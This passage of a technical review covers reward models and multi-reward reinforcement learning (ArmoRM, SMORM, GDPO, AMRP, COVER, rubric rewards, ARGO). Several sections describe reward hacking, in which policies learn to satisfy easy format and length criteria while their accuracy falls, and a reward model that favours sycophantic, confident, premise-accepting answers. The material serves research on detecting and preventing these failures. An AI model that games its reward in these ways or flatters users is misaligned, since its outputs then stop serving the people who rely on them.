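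They also found that averaging over types of bias can be misleading. Leading reward models tended to give higher scores to sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that fitted stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies partly cancelled out, leaving overall bias scores near zero. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

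ArmoRM also looks weaker at recognising correct answers outside RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests reward models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following, where a program can check the answers. It measures the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. ArmoRM averaged 0.599, with results between 0.538 and 0.678. Athene-RM-8B, another reward model, averaged 0.615.

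These results are much weaker than ArmoRM's 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning category. The tests are not directly comparable, and the newer one may be harder because its correct and incorrect answers come from the same language model. But best-of-n selection is more like the newer test, since it also chooses among answers from one model.

FsfairX, the model ArmoRM is built on, has a related weakness. On *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests sensitivity to subtle differences and to style, it scored 86.5% at the easy level but 43.3% at the hard level, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM may have inherited some of this weakness, though its large improvement on Chat Hard suggests that its new heads and weights could have corrected part of it.

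A high score on the original RewardBench has also become less informative. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 95.0 on it but only 76.5 on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025). Leading models had particular difficulty with instruction following, mathematics and factual accuracy on the newer benchmark.

### Training overall and separate scores together

ArmoRM's developers added criterion scores to a reward model whose features no longer changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead train the features, an overall score and the criterion scores at the same time. Their method, SMORM, minimises

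loss = Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs + squared error on criterion ratings

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can use the overall score, the average of the criterion scores, or the average of the two.

Zhang and colleagues connect the two kinds of training by proving that accurate scores imply accurate preference probabilities. For the overall score, their bound is

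average error in probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × mean squared error of the score)

For example, if the mean squared error is 0.08, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.10 on average. According to another theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of score, given certain assumptions and enough data.

They also prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average criterion score:

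average criterion score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the features. The proof assumes that criterion ratings tend to be higher for preferred responses.

This guarantee covers only the average, so a single criterion can still score poorly. Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 0.2 and the overall score is 2, so the average must be at least 0.8. Four criterion scores of 1.2 and one of −0.8 meet this requirement exactly. With HelpSteer2's criteria, extra verbosity and complexity also raise the average, as if they were improvements. Because the theorem assumes bounded features, the inequality always holds if ε is large enough, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is small.

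Joint training made the criterion scores better at predicting overall preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 preference pairs, the RewardBench result for the average criterion score rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. With UltraFeedback ratings and 400,000 pairs, it rose from 76.3% to 80.7%, but accuracy in the Chat Hard category fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

These tests do not show that the honesty score became better at measuring honesty. Training on preference pairs fits the shared features to what people like overall, which could make the criterion scores more alike. Each score would then predict preferences better but measure its named criterion less accurately. Measuring each score's error on the ratings for its criterion, and its correlation with the other scores, would test this.

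Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version with a gating network like ArmoRM's. It matched ArmoRM's average on RewardBench with far less data:

| | SMORM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 20,000 | 585,400 |
| Preference pairs for the gating network | 80,000 | 1,004,400 |
| Chat | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 85.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning | 91.3% | 97.3% |
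| Average | 90.4% | 90.4% |

ArmoRM's safety result here is lower than the 92.2% in its own paper. The two models' averages are equal, but SMORM leads by 8.3 points on Chat Hard and ArmoRM leads by 6.0 points on Reasoning. SMORM started from a newer Llama model and used different preference pairs, so joint training may not fully explain why it needed less data.

Unlike ArmoRM's developers, Zhang and colleagues tested for reward hacking by training policies against their reward models. In the harder setting, the policy's prompts came from a different collection than the reward model's training data. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the policy's collection, served as the "gold" measure of true quality. If the tested reward model's score rises during training while the gold score falls, that is a sign of reward hacking.

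With reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, SMORM had higher gold scores than every rival, both in PPO and in best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, improved slightly in best-of-n selection but got worse during PPO. This suggests that controlling length alone is not enough.

Combining separately trained overall and criterion models helped in PPO, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak criterion scores. SMORM's overall score did about as well alone as when averaged with the criterion scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from the shared features. With the larger Mistral model, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear reward hacking in this setting, though SMORM still had higher gold scores.

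The gold judge is itself a reward model that gives a single score. A policy that became more helpful but less honest could earn a higher gold score, which would count as an improvement in this experiment.

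## Several rewards summed in reinforcement learning: GDPO and AMRP

A reward model such as ArmoRM can give separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Developers of reasoning models often add rewards for things a program can check, such as whether an answer is right or short enough. But a training algorithm that sums these rewards merges the criteria into one number again.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

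GRPO first appeared in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 later applied the approach at larger scale. GRPO makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of the group sampled for the same prompt. With several rewards, developers usually add them up for each response and then calculate

advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

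*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this calculation can produce the same advantages from different combinations of rewards. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which again gives −0.71 and +0.71. The better response in the second group met both criteria instead of one, but the training signal is no stronger.

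Without the division, these two cases would get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But Liu and colleagues calculate that leaving it out adds few distinct advantage values in larger groups, and in one of their experiments doing so stopped the policy from learning the required format at all.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), changes the order of the steps. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Before that final step, the two methods compare as follows:

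| Scores of the two responses | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO separates the first two cases but not the third. The response (1, 0) gets +0.71 for the first reward and −0.71 for the second, and the other response gets the reverse, so both total zero. If the first reward is for accuracy and the second for format, training treats a correct but badly formatted answer and a wrong but well-formatted one as equally good.

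The tie holds for a group of any size that contains only these two score vectors, because one reward is then always 1 minus the other. Liu and colleagues give a group of three, with scores of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), as a case where GDPO produces non-zero advantages. The separate advantages for the first reward are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, but those for the second are the same numbers with opposite signs, so the sums are zero.

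GDPO can break the tie when the group also contains other responses. Take four responses with scores of (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO gives the first three the same advantage of 0.50. GDPO gives 0.37 to the first two and 0.63 to the third, because only one response met the second criterion. Rare successes therefore get a larger advantage, which helps when the hard criterion is also the important one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as implicit reward weighting, in which conflicting criteria can still interfere with each other. *GD²PO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the final sum, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that a response with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough.

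When scores are continuous, like ArmoRM's, GDPO can also give a small difference on one criterion as much weight as a large difference on another. Suppose a group has two responses, and the first scores 0.90 on honesty and 0.50 on style, while the second scores 0.30 and 0.52. GRPO compares totals of 1.40 and 0.82 and favours the first. GDPO rescales both gaps to the same size, so the style difference of 0.02 cancels the honesty difference of 0.60 and the responses tie. Larger groups soften this effect, but GDPO still gives every criterion the same spread within a group, even when the differences on one of them are mostly noise.

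GRPO has its own problem with such scores, since it cannot distinguish between two responses with the same total. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on training models to caption images. They used GDPO's normalisation with continuous rewards for precision, coverage and language quality, and report that this worked better than GRPO.

### GDPO on tool use, mathematics and code

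Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a search function, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The table gives averages over five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
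| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers then measured how often each policy solved problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and how often its responses went over the limit:

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Over the limit before training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
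|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO had higher accuracy and fewer over-long responses than GRPO for all three models. But both methods lowered every model's accuracy on that test, so shortening the responses meant losing some correct answers. Accuracy on the other four mathematics tests mostly rose. Across the five tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and had fewer over-long responses in all 15, so its advantage is clearer for length than for correctness.

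The training curves for the smallest model show how this happened. With either method, the policy reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with both methods, but it recovered further with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

A third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (2.5% against 3.9%) and fewer of its responses exceeded the length limit (15.8% against 19.3%).

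### When lowering a weight changes little

A developer who cares more about correctness than length can lower the weight on the length reward, but a moderate cut may have little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of over-long AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points. The policy clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25. The researchers explain that when one reward is much easier to earn, the policy tends to maximise it regardless of the weights.

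Changing the reward itself worked better. In the revised version, a response earns the length reward only if it is also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy rose only to 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long responses.

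The condition prevents the tie because a wrong answer can no longer earn the length reward. The only possible score vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which all have different totals. Llama 2's safety threshold and the bonus for concise responses in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* similarly stop a response from earning credit on one criterion while failing a more important one. With any such rule, developers must decide in advance which criterion takes priority.

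### How the easy criteria take over

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies how summing rewards in a fixed way affects a whole training run. It uses the term "profile aliasing" for different score vectors that have the same total. With equal weights, an answer scores 1 whether it is only correct, only well formatted or only short enough, so the update treats all three cases alike.

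They argue that this can lead to a second problem, which they call shortcut lock-in. The policy learns the easy criteria first, and its responses then become so similar that it rarely produces the examples it needs to learn the hard criterion.

One of their mathematics runs shows this happening. Each response could earn up to 1 point each for accuracy, format and length, with equal weights. The format reward required a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The length reward was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000. The averages changed as follows in five training steps:

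| | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.445 | 1.973 |
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 |

The total reward rose by more than a third while accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Responses became much shorter, and the most common kind was wrong but received full scores for format and length.

Aliasing explains only part of this. A wrong answer with good format and length scores 2, while a correct answer that fails on both scores 1, so summing the rewards favors the wrong answer. If seven of the eight responses in a group are of the first kind and one is of the second, the mean total is 1.875 and the standard deviation is 0.35, which gives the only correct response an advantage of −2.47. GDPO gives the same figure before its final step, because the correct response gains 2.47 for accuracy but loses 2.47 on each of the other two rewards.

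A response that meets all three criteria would have a large positive advantage in such a group, but the policy has to generate one first. Groups with no correct answer provide no training signal for accuracy. If every problem were equally hard, the share of eight-response groups with no correct answer would rise from 9% at an accuracy of 0.258 to 47% at 0.090.

Yuan and colleagues stress that this kind of reward hacking doesn't require a faulty reward. Each of the three rewards measured something the developers wanted, but equal weights made format and length together worth twice as much as a correct answer, which is hard to defend for a mathematics model.

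### Three signals for changing the weights

Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from three signals for each criterion:

- Shortfall: how far its average score is below the average for all criteria.
- Volatility: how much its scores vary in proportion to their average.
- Progress: whether its average has recently risen, stayed still or fallen.

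All three are based on moving averages, which reduce the effect of any single batch. AMRP converts them into positive numbers with these formulas, where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)):

shortfall factor = softplus( 5 × (average over all criteria − criterion's average) )

volatility factor = 1 + standard deviation / criterion's average

progress factor = softplus( −5 × recent change in the criterion's average )

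The constants are for the mathematics experiments. AMRP multiplies the three factors together for each criterion, then scales the results so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while format and length each average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and none of them is changing. The overall average is 0.67. For accuracy, the shortfall factor is 2.43 and the volatility factor is 3. For format and length, they are 0.27 and 1.33. The progress factor is the same for all three, so it has no effect. The weights are 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. A correct answer with poor format and length now scores 2.73, against 0.27 for a wrong answer that meets the other two criteria, so the ranking has reversed.

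AMRP sets weights according to how well the policy is doing on each criterion, regardless of how much the criterion matters. In mathematics, the hardest criterion was also the most important, but if a trivial criterion were the hardest, it would receive the extra weight. A developer can counter this by multiplying the weights by fixed priorities, but still has to choose those priorities. *MO-GRPO* (2025), an earlier method, sets weights automatically from the variance of each reward so that all rewards contribute equally to training, but the choice to treat them equally is also a value judgement.

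### A lower mean with more correct answers

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. They compared AMRP against fixed weights and against two single-signal versions of an earlier method, DRBO. One version raises the weight of criteria with low scores, and the other raises the weight of criteria that are improving.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
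|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, improving scores | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights raised the mean from 45.97 to 75.35 while accuracy fell by 18 points. A developer who chose a model by the mean would miss this masked regression and would also rank AMRP last of the four training methods, although it is the only one that made the model better at mathematics.

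The mean of the three columns is misleading partly because it counts much the same failure twice. For the trained models, format and length measure almost the same thing. A response that reaches the 3,000-token limit loses its length reward and usually its format reward too, because it stops before finishing the answer block.

AMRP isn't better at everything, though. About 30% of its responses failed the format test, which matters if another program has to read the answers. If accuracy has a weight of w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, AMRP beats fixed weights when w is above 0.51, and beats the better version of DRBO when w is above 0.73. Most people would probably give accuracy that much weight in mathematics, since they can't use a wrong answer however neat it is. But they have to choose the weights before they can use the table to decide which model is best.

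AMRP's advantage over fixed weights is better supported than its advantage over the untrained model. When Yuan and colleagues varied AMRP's settings one at a time, average accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72. Even the lowest figure is far above the 37.53 for fixed weights, but it is slightly below the 55.92 from before training, and the headline result comes from the best setting they tried. The main results also come from single runs. The AIME test has only 30 problems. The researchers ran each one 32 times, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so the repeats add little information. AMRP's AIME score of 32%, against 18% for the better version of DRBO, is therefore a difference of about four problems.

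The harm from a fixed sum also depends heavily on the training algorithm. With fixed equal weights, average accuracy was 37.53 with GRPO, 52.54 with GDPO and 54.34 with PPO. Adding AMRP raised GDPO to 57.24 and PPO to 57.79. PPO's policies reached only 53% on format, so they may have avoided the shortcut partly by learning the easy criteria less thoroughly.

The base model matters too. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started with an accuracy of just 8.49, improved to 15.87 with fixed weights and 18.60 with AMRP.

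A similar shortcut appeared when models had to answer questions and cite the passages supplied. Training with fixed weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 on ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, but lowered its correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. In one example from these tasks, the answer was a person's name, but the model cited the right document and described a government department without giving the name. With AMRP, Llama's correctness on ELI5 reached 65.33 and its citation score 76.98, the largest improvement in the paper.

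### Training on ArmoRM's scores

The rewards so far came mostly from automatic checks. Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on three of ArmoRM's scores, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, using prompts from HelpSteer2. They then tested the policies on prompts from three chat benchmarks and averaged the same three scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before training | Fixed equal weights | AMRP |
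|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.91 | 78.92 | 79.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.75 | 81.01 | 81.55 |

AMRP leads by just over half a point. The researchers explain that the three scores are highly correlated and mostly rise together, so there is little imbalance to correct. This fits HelpSteer2, where human ratings of helpfulness and correctness are nearly identical.

ArmoRM both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the experiment shows that policies can learn to raise ArmoRM's scores on new prompts. It can't show whether the answers became more helpful or correct, or whether the policies found a weakness in ArmoRM. Either could explain the 21-point rise for Qwen3-4B. Human judges or an unrelated reward model could help tell which happened. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP balances rewards without checking whether they are valid.

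### Which criteria fall while others rise

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested whether better ways of combining rewards prevent such losses. They call it cross-objective interference when one criterion falls clearly below its peak during training while another improves. They compared nine existing methods, including the plain weighted sum, Tchebycheff scalarisation and several that adjust the weights or combine separate updates for each criterion.

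On mathematics problems, interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs with three small models, and accuracy was the criterion that fell in all 19. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all the criteria together. Among larger models, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.67 to 0.51, while that of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

With the plain sum, small Qwen2.5 models showed losses on other tasks as well:

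| Task | What fell | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Share passing all tests, from 0.565 to 0.424 | Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 |
| Summarising news | Coverage, from 0.241 to 0.054 | Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and faithfulness rose |
| Following instructions | Helpfulness, by 0.04 | Obedience to stated constraints rose by 0.19 |

The reward definitions explain some of this. A response earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average response so far in training. As responses shrink, that average falls and the target becomes stricter, with no minimum length. "Faithfulness" measured how much of the summary's wording also appeared in a reference summary, so a four-token summary can score well. "Helpfulness" was just the word count, capped at 150, so it conflicted with conciseness by design. Gentler length rewards might cause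 less interference.

To check that the loss of accuracy came from combining the criteria, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Training on conciseness alone reduced the responses to about two tokens and the accuracy to zero.

### Covariance as a warning sign

Lu and Jiang explain interference through covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. For a small training step of size η, they prove that

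change in a criterion ≈ η × covariance(criterion, total score)

where the covariance is across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A criterion improves if responses with high totals also tend to do well on it.

Under the mathematics rewards of Yuan and colleagues, a correct response that fails on format and length gets a total of 1, while a wrong response that meets both of those criteria gets 2. If a policy produces each kind half the time, the covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.025, from 50% to 47.5%. If accuracy had a weight of 3, the totals would be 3 and 2, the covariance would be +0.25 and accuracy would rise by the same amount.

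This rule explains some of the observed losses. In the instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was close to zero on average and negative for 42% of prompts, and helpfulness did not improve. But in the mathematics task, accuracy had a negative covariance for almost no prompts and still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the rule covering only a single step. That seems incomplete, because if the rule held at each small step, a covariance that stayed positive should keep accuracy rising. The idealised step also adjusts the responses to each prompt independently, whereas real training changes parameters that all prompts share, which may cause the extra loss.

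Their remedy, called COVER, keeps a moving average of each criterion's covariance with the training signal and raises the criterion's weight whenever that average is below a target. It never lowers a weight directly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, averaged over three runs:

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
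|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

COVER did no better than the plain sum at a target of 0.15, which is within the covariance's normal range. It helped at targets of 0.20 and above, which the covariance never reached, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. In this experiment, the benefit seems to come from steadily increasing that weight rather than from detecting when accuracy is at risk. A schedule that raised the weight at the same rate without measuring covariance would test this.

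COVER also reduced the loss in the programming task, where the final pass rate was 0.475 instead of 0.424. It did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries. Lu and Jiang conclude that it works best when a criterion declines gradually, because the weights need time to adjust.

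## Written rubrics as visible criteria: Rubrics as Rewards and ARGO

ArmoRM's nineteen scores have short names, such as honesty, that don't specify exactly what they measure. A rubric instead states each criterion in a full sentence, and a language model, here called the grader, checks the response against it. Developers often have a new rubric written for each prompt, so a question about a drug gets criteria about that drug instead of a general score for correctness.

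### How a language model writes a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote each rubric from the question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's judgement. Each item had to be clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. The models also labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics have 7.5 items on average.

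One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The essential items are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. An important item is explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

A doctor can read this rubric and object to an item, which is much harder with a score computed from a model's internal features. But any mistakes in the reference answer carry over to the items. If 150 were the wrong amount, training would reward the policy for repeating it.

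### Adding up the items or asking for one rating

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader decides whether the response meets each item, and a formula combines the results:

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

The July 2025 version of the paper sets the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

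Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. An invented rubric with four items scores two responses like this:

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Important: suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Optional: avoids jargon | 0.3 | No | Yes |
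| Pitfall: avoids claiming that a small dose is always safe | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit reward | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both responses earn 1.8 of the 2.8 available, although B leaves out the warning. This is profile aliasing among written items. If the weights were equal, as *RubricArmor* (2026) sets them, B would win 0.75 to 0.50. A developer who notices the problem can raise the essential item's weight to 2.0, so that A wins 0.74 to 0.47.

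With implicit aggregation, the grader might give A a 7 and B a 3 because it gives the missing warning a lot of weight. Another grader might give A a 5 and B a 6. The rating doesn't show which items the response met or how much each one counted, so readers can see the criteria but not the trade-off between them.

The wording of pitfalls can also make the explicit formula reward the wrong responses. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting one is good. But their instructions for writing medical rubrics ask for items that begin "Does not mention" and have a negative weight, and the bicarbonate rubric includes an item about not mentioning the risks of correcting too fast. Unless the researchers reworded such items before training, a grader that read this one literally and used a weight of +0.8 would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

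### Results on medical and science questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by clinicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These are the July 2025 results, with rubrics by GPT-4o where the rubric was specific to the prompt:

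| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained base model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One rating, compared with the reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four generic items, added up | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Rubric for each prompt, added up | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Rubric for each prompt, one rating | 31.9% | 36.6% |

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation on both tests. In medicine, it improved on rating without a rubric by a relative 28%. Explicit aggregation, which adds up the items, helped in medicine, but in science it left the policy no better than the untrained model.

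The science results are less certain, because the standard deviation over four repeated evaluations was between one and four points. The best science result in this version used rubrics written by o3-mini and was 13% above the rating without a rubric. The conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* reports gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

Giving the grader a rubric was hardly better than showing it the reference answer (31.9% against 31.6% in medicine), so much of the benefit may come from the information in that answer. In a later experiment, policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench when o3-mini had seen a reference answer and 32.4% when it had not. Rubrics helped weak graders most. They raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter grader and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

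Gunjal and colleagues also removed the importance labels from the rubrics, and the policy's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. If the labels have little effect on the grader's scores, a developer who changes an item from "optional" to "essential" may not change the reward. With the explicit formula, a new weight is at least certain to have an effect.

### ARGO: a readable rubric for an existing reward model

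Rubrics can also help a developer find out what an existing reward model has learned. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
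2. A fixed grader uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and ARGO measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that match well.
4. ARGO rewrites the instructions for the next round based on what worked and what didn't.

If the reward model gives response A a probability p of being better and the grader gives it a probability q, the mismatch for that pair is

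p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p) / (1 − q) )

ARGO minimises the average of this quantity, known as the KL divergence. If p is 0.8, the divergence is zero when q is also 0.8, 0.09 when q is 0.6, and 0.53 when q is 0.3. The penalty is therefore small when a rubric gets the strength of a preference wrong, but large when it reverses the preference.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models, one trained on labels from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on labels from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. For the first model, the rubric's choice matched the reward model's in about 76% of held-out pairs. When ARGO learned from the users' original labels instead, accuracy was about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in those labels. The rubric still differs from the reward model on about one pair in four, so it is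 a summary that may miss preferences affecting only a few responses.

The rubric for ordinary users revealed several preferences that OpenAI would not want to train into a policy. It describes concrete output such as code and lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favours answers that accept the user's premise and have a confident, affirming tone, and it penalises refusing to guess. Sodhi and colleagues connect these preferences to the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

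The experts' reward model put more weight on accuracy and directness, and penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. But it tolerated answers in the wrong language if they read naturally. ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that judges web pages. That model gave more weight to layout than to whether a page worked, and in one example it preferred a page with broken buttons.

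A rubric can match a reward model's choices without identifying what caused them. For example, confident answers may also be more detailed, and the model could be responding to the detail. A developer could test this by rewriting an answer in a different tone and checking whether its score changes.

The rubrics also changed form during training. Early rubrics for the experts' model had many caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with instructions that facilitate harm. Later ones used explicit weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The final rubrics, which matched the reward model best, dropped most of the caps and weights and left the grader to combine the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the grader also did better when it combined the items itself. In both cases, the better-performing version gave developers less information about how the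 criteria trade off.

Sodhi and colleagues did not train a policy on an ARGO rubric. They propose this as a next step, in which a developer would edit a rubric, train a policy with a grader that uses it, and check for both the intended change and new faults. So it is unknown whether deleting the line about a confident tone would produce a less flattering policy, since the grader might score confident answers higher even without that line.

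*Auto-Rubric* (2025) also turns preferences into written rubrics, with as few as 70 examples and without training the model's parameters. It reports results that match or exceed those of fully trained reward models.

### Ordered rules instead of weights

Developers who don't want good style to make up for a serious error can rank the criteria by priority. A lexicographic rule compares responses on the most important criteria first and uses the others only to break ties.

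*EvoIdeator* (2026) applies this idea to a model that writes research proposals. The grader checks nine items separately. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks and a sound method. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length.

The paper describes a strict hierarchy in which a proposal must satisfy the primary items before the secondary ones count. But the formula it prints does almost the opposite. If a proposal passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items passed. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items passed, including secondary ones. The table compares this formula with two rules that would follow the description more closely:

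| Items passed | Printed formula | Secondary items count only after four primary ones | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary, 4 secondary | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| 4 primary, 4 secondary | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 primary, 0 secondary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 primary, 4 secondary | 5 | 9 | 29 |

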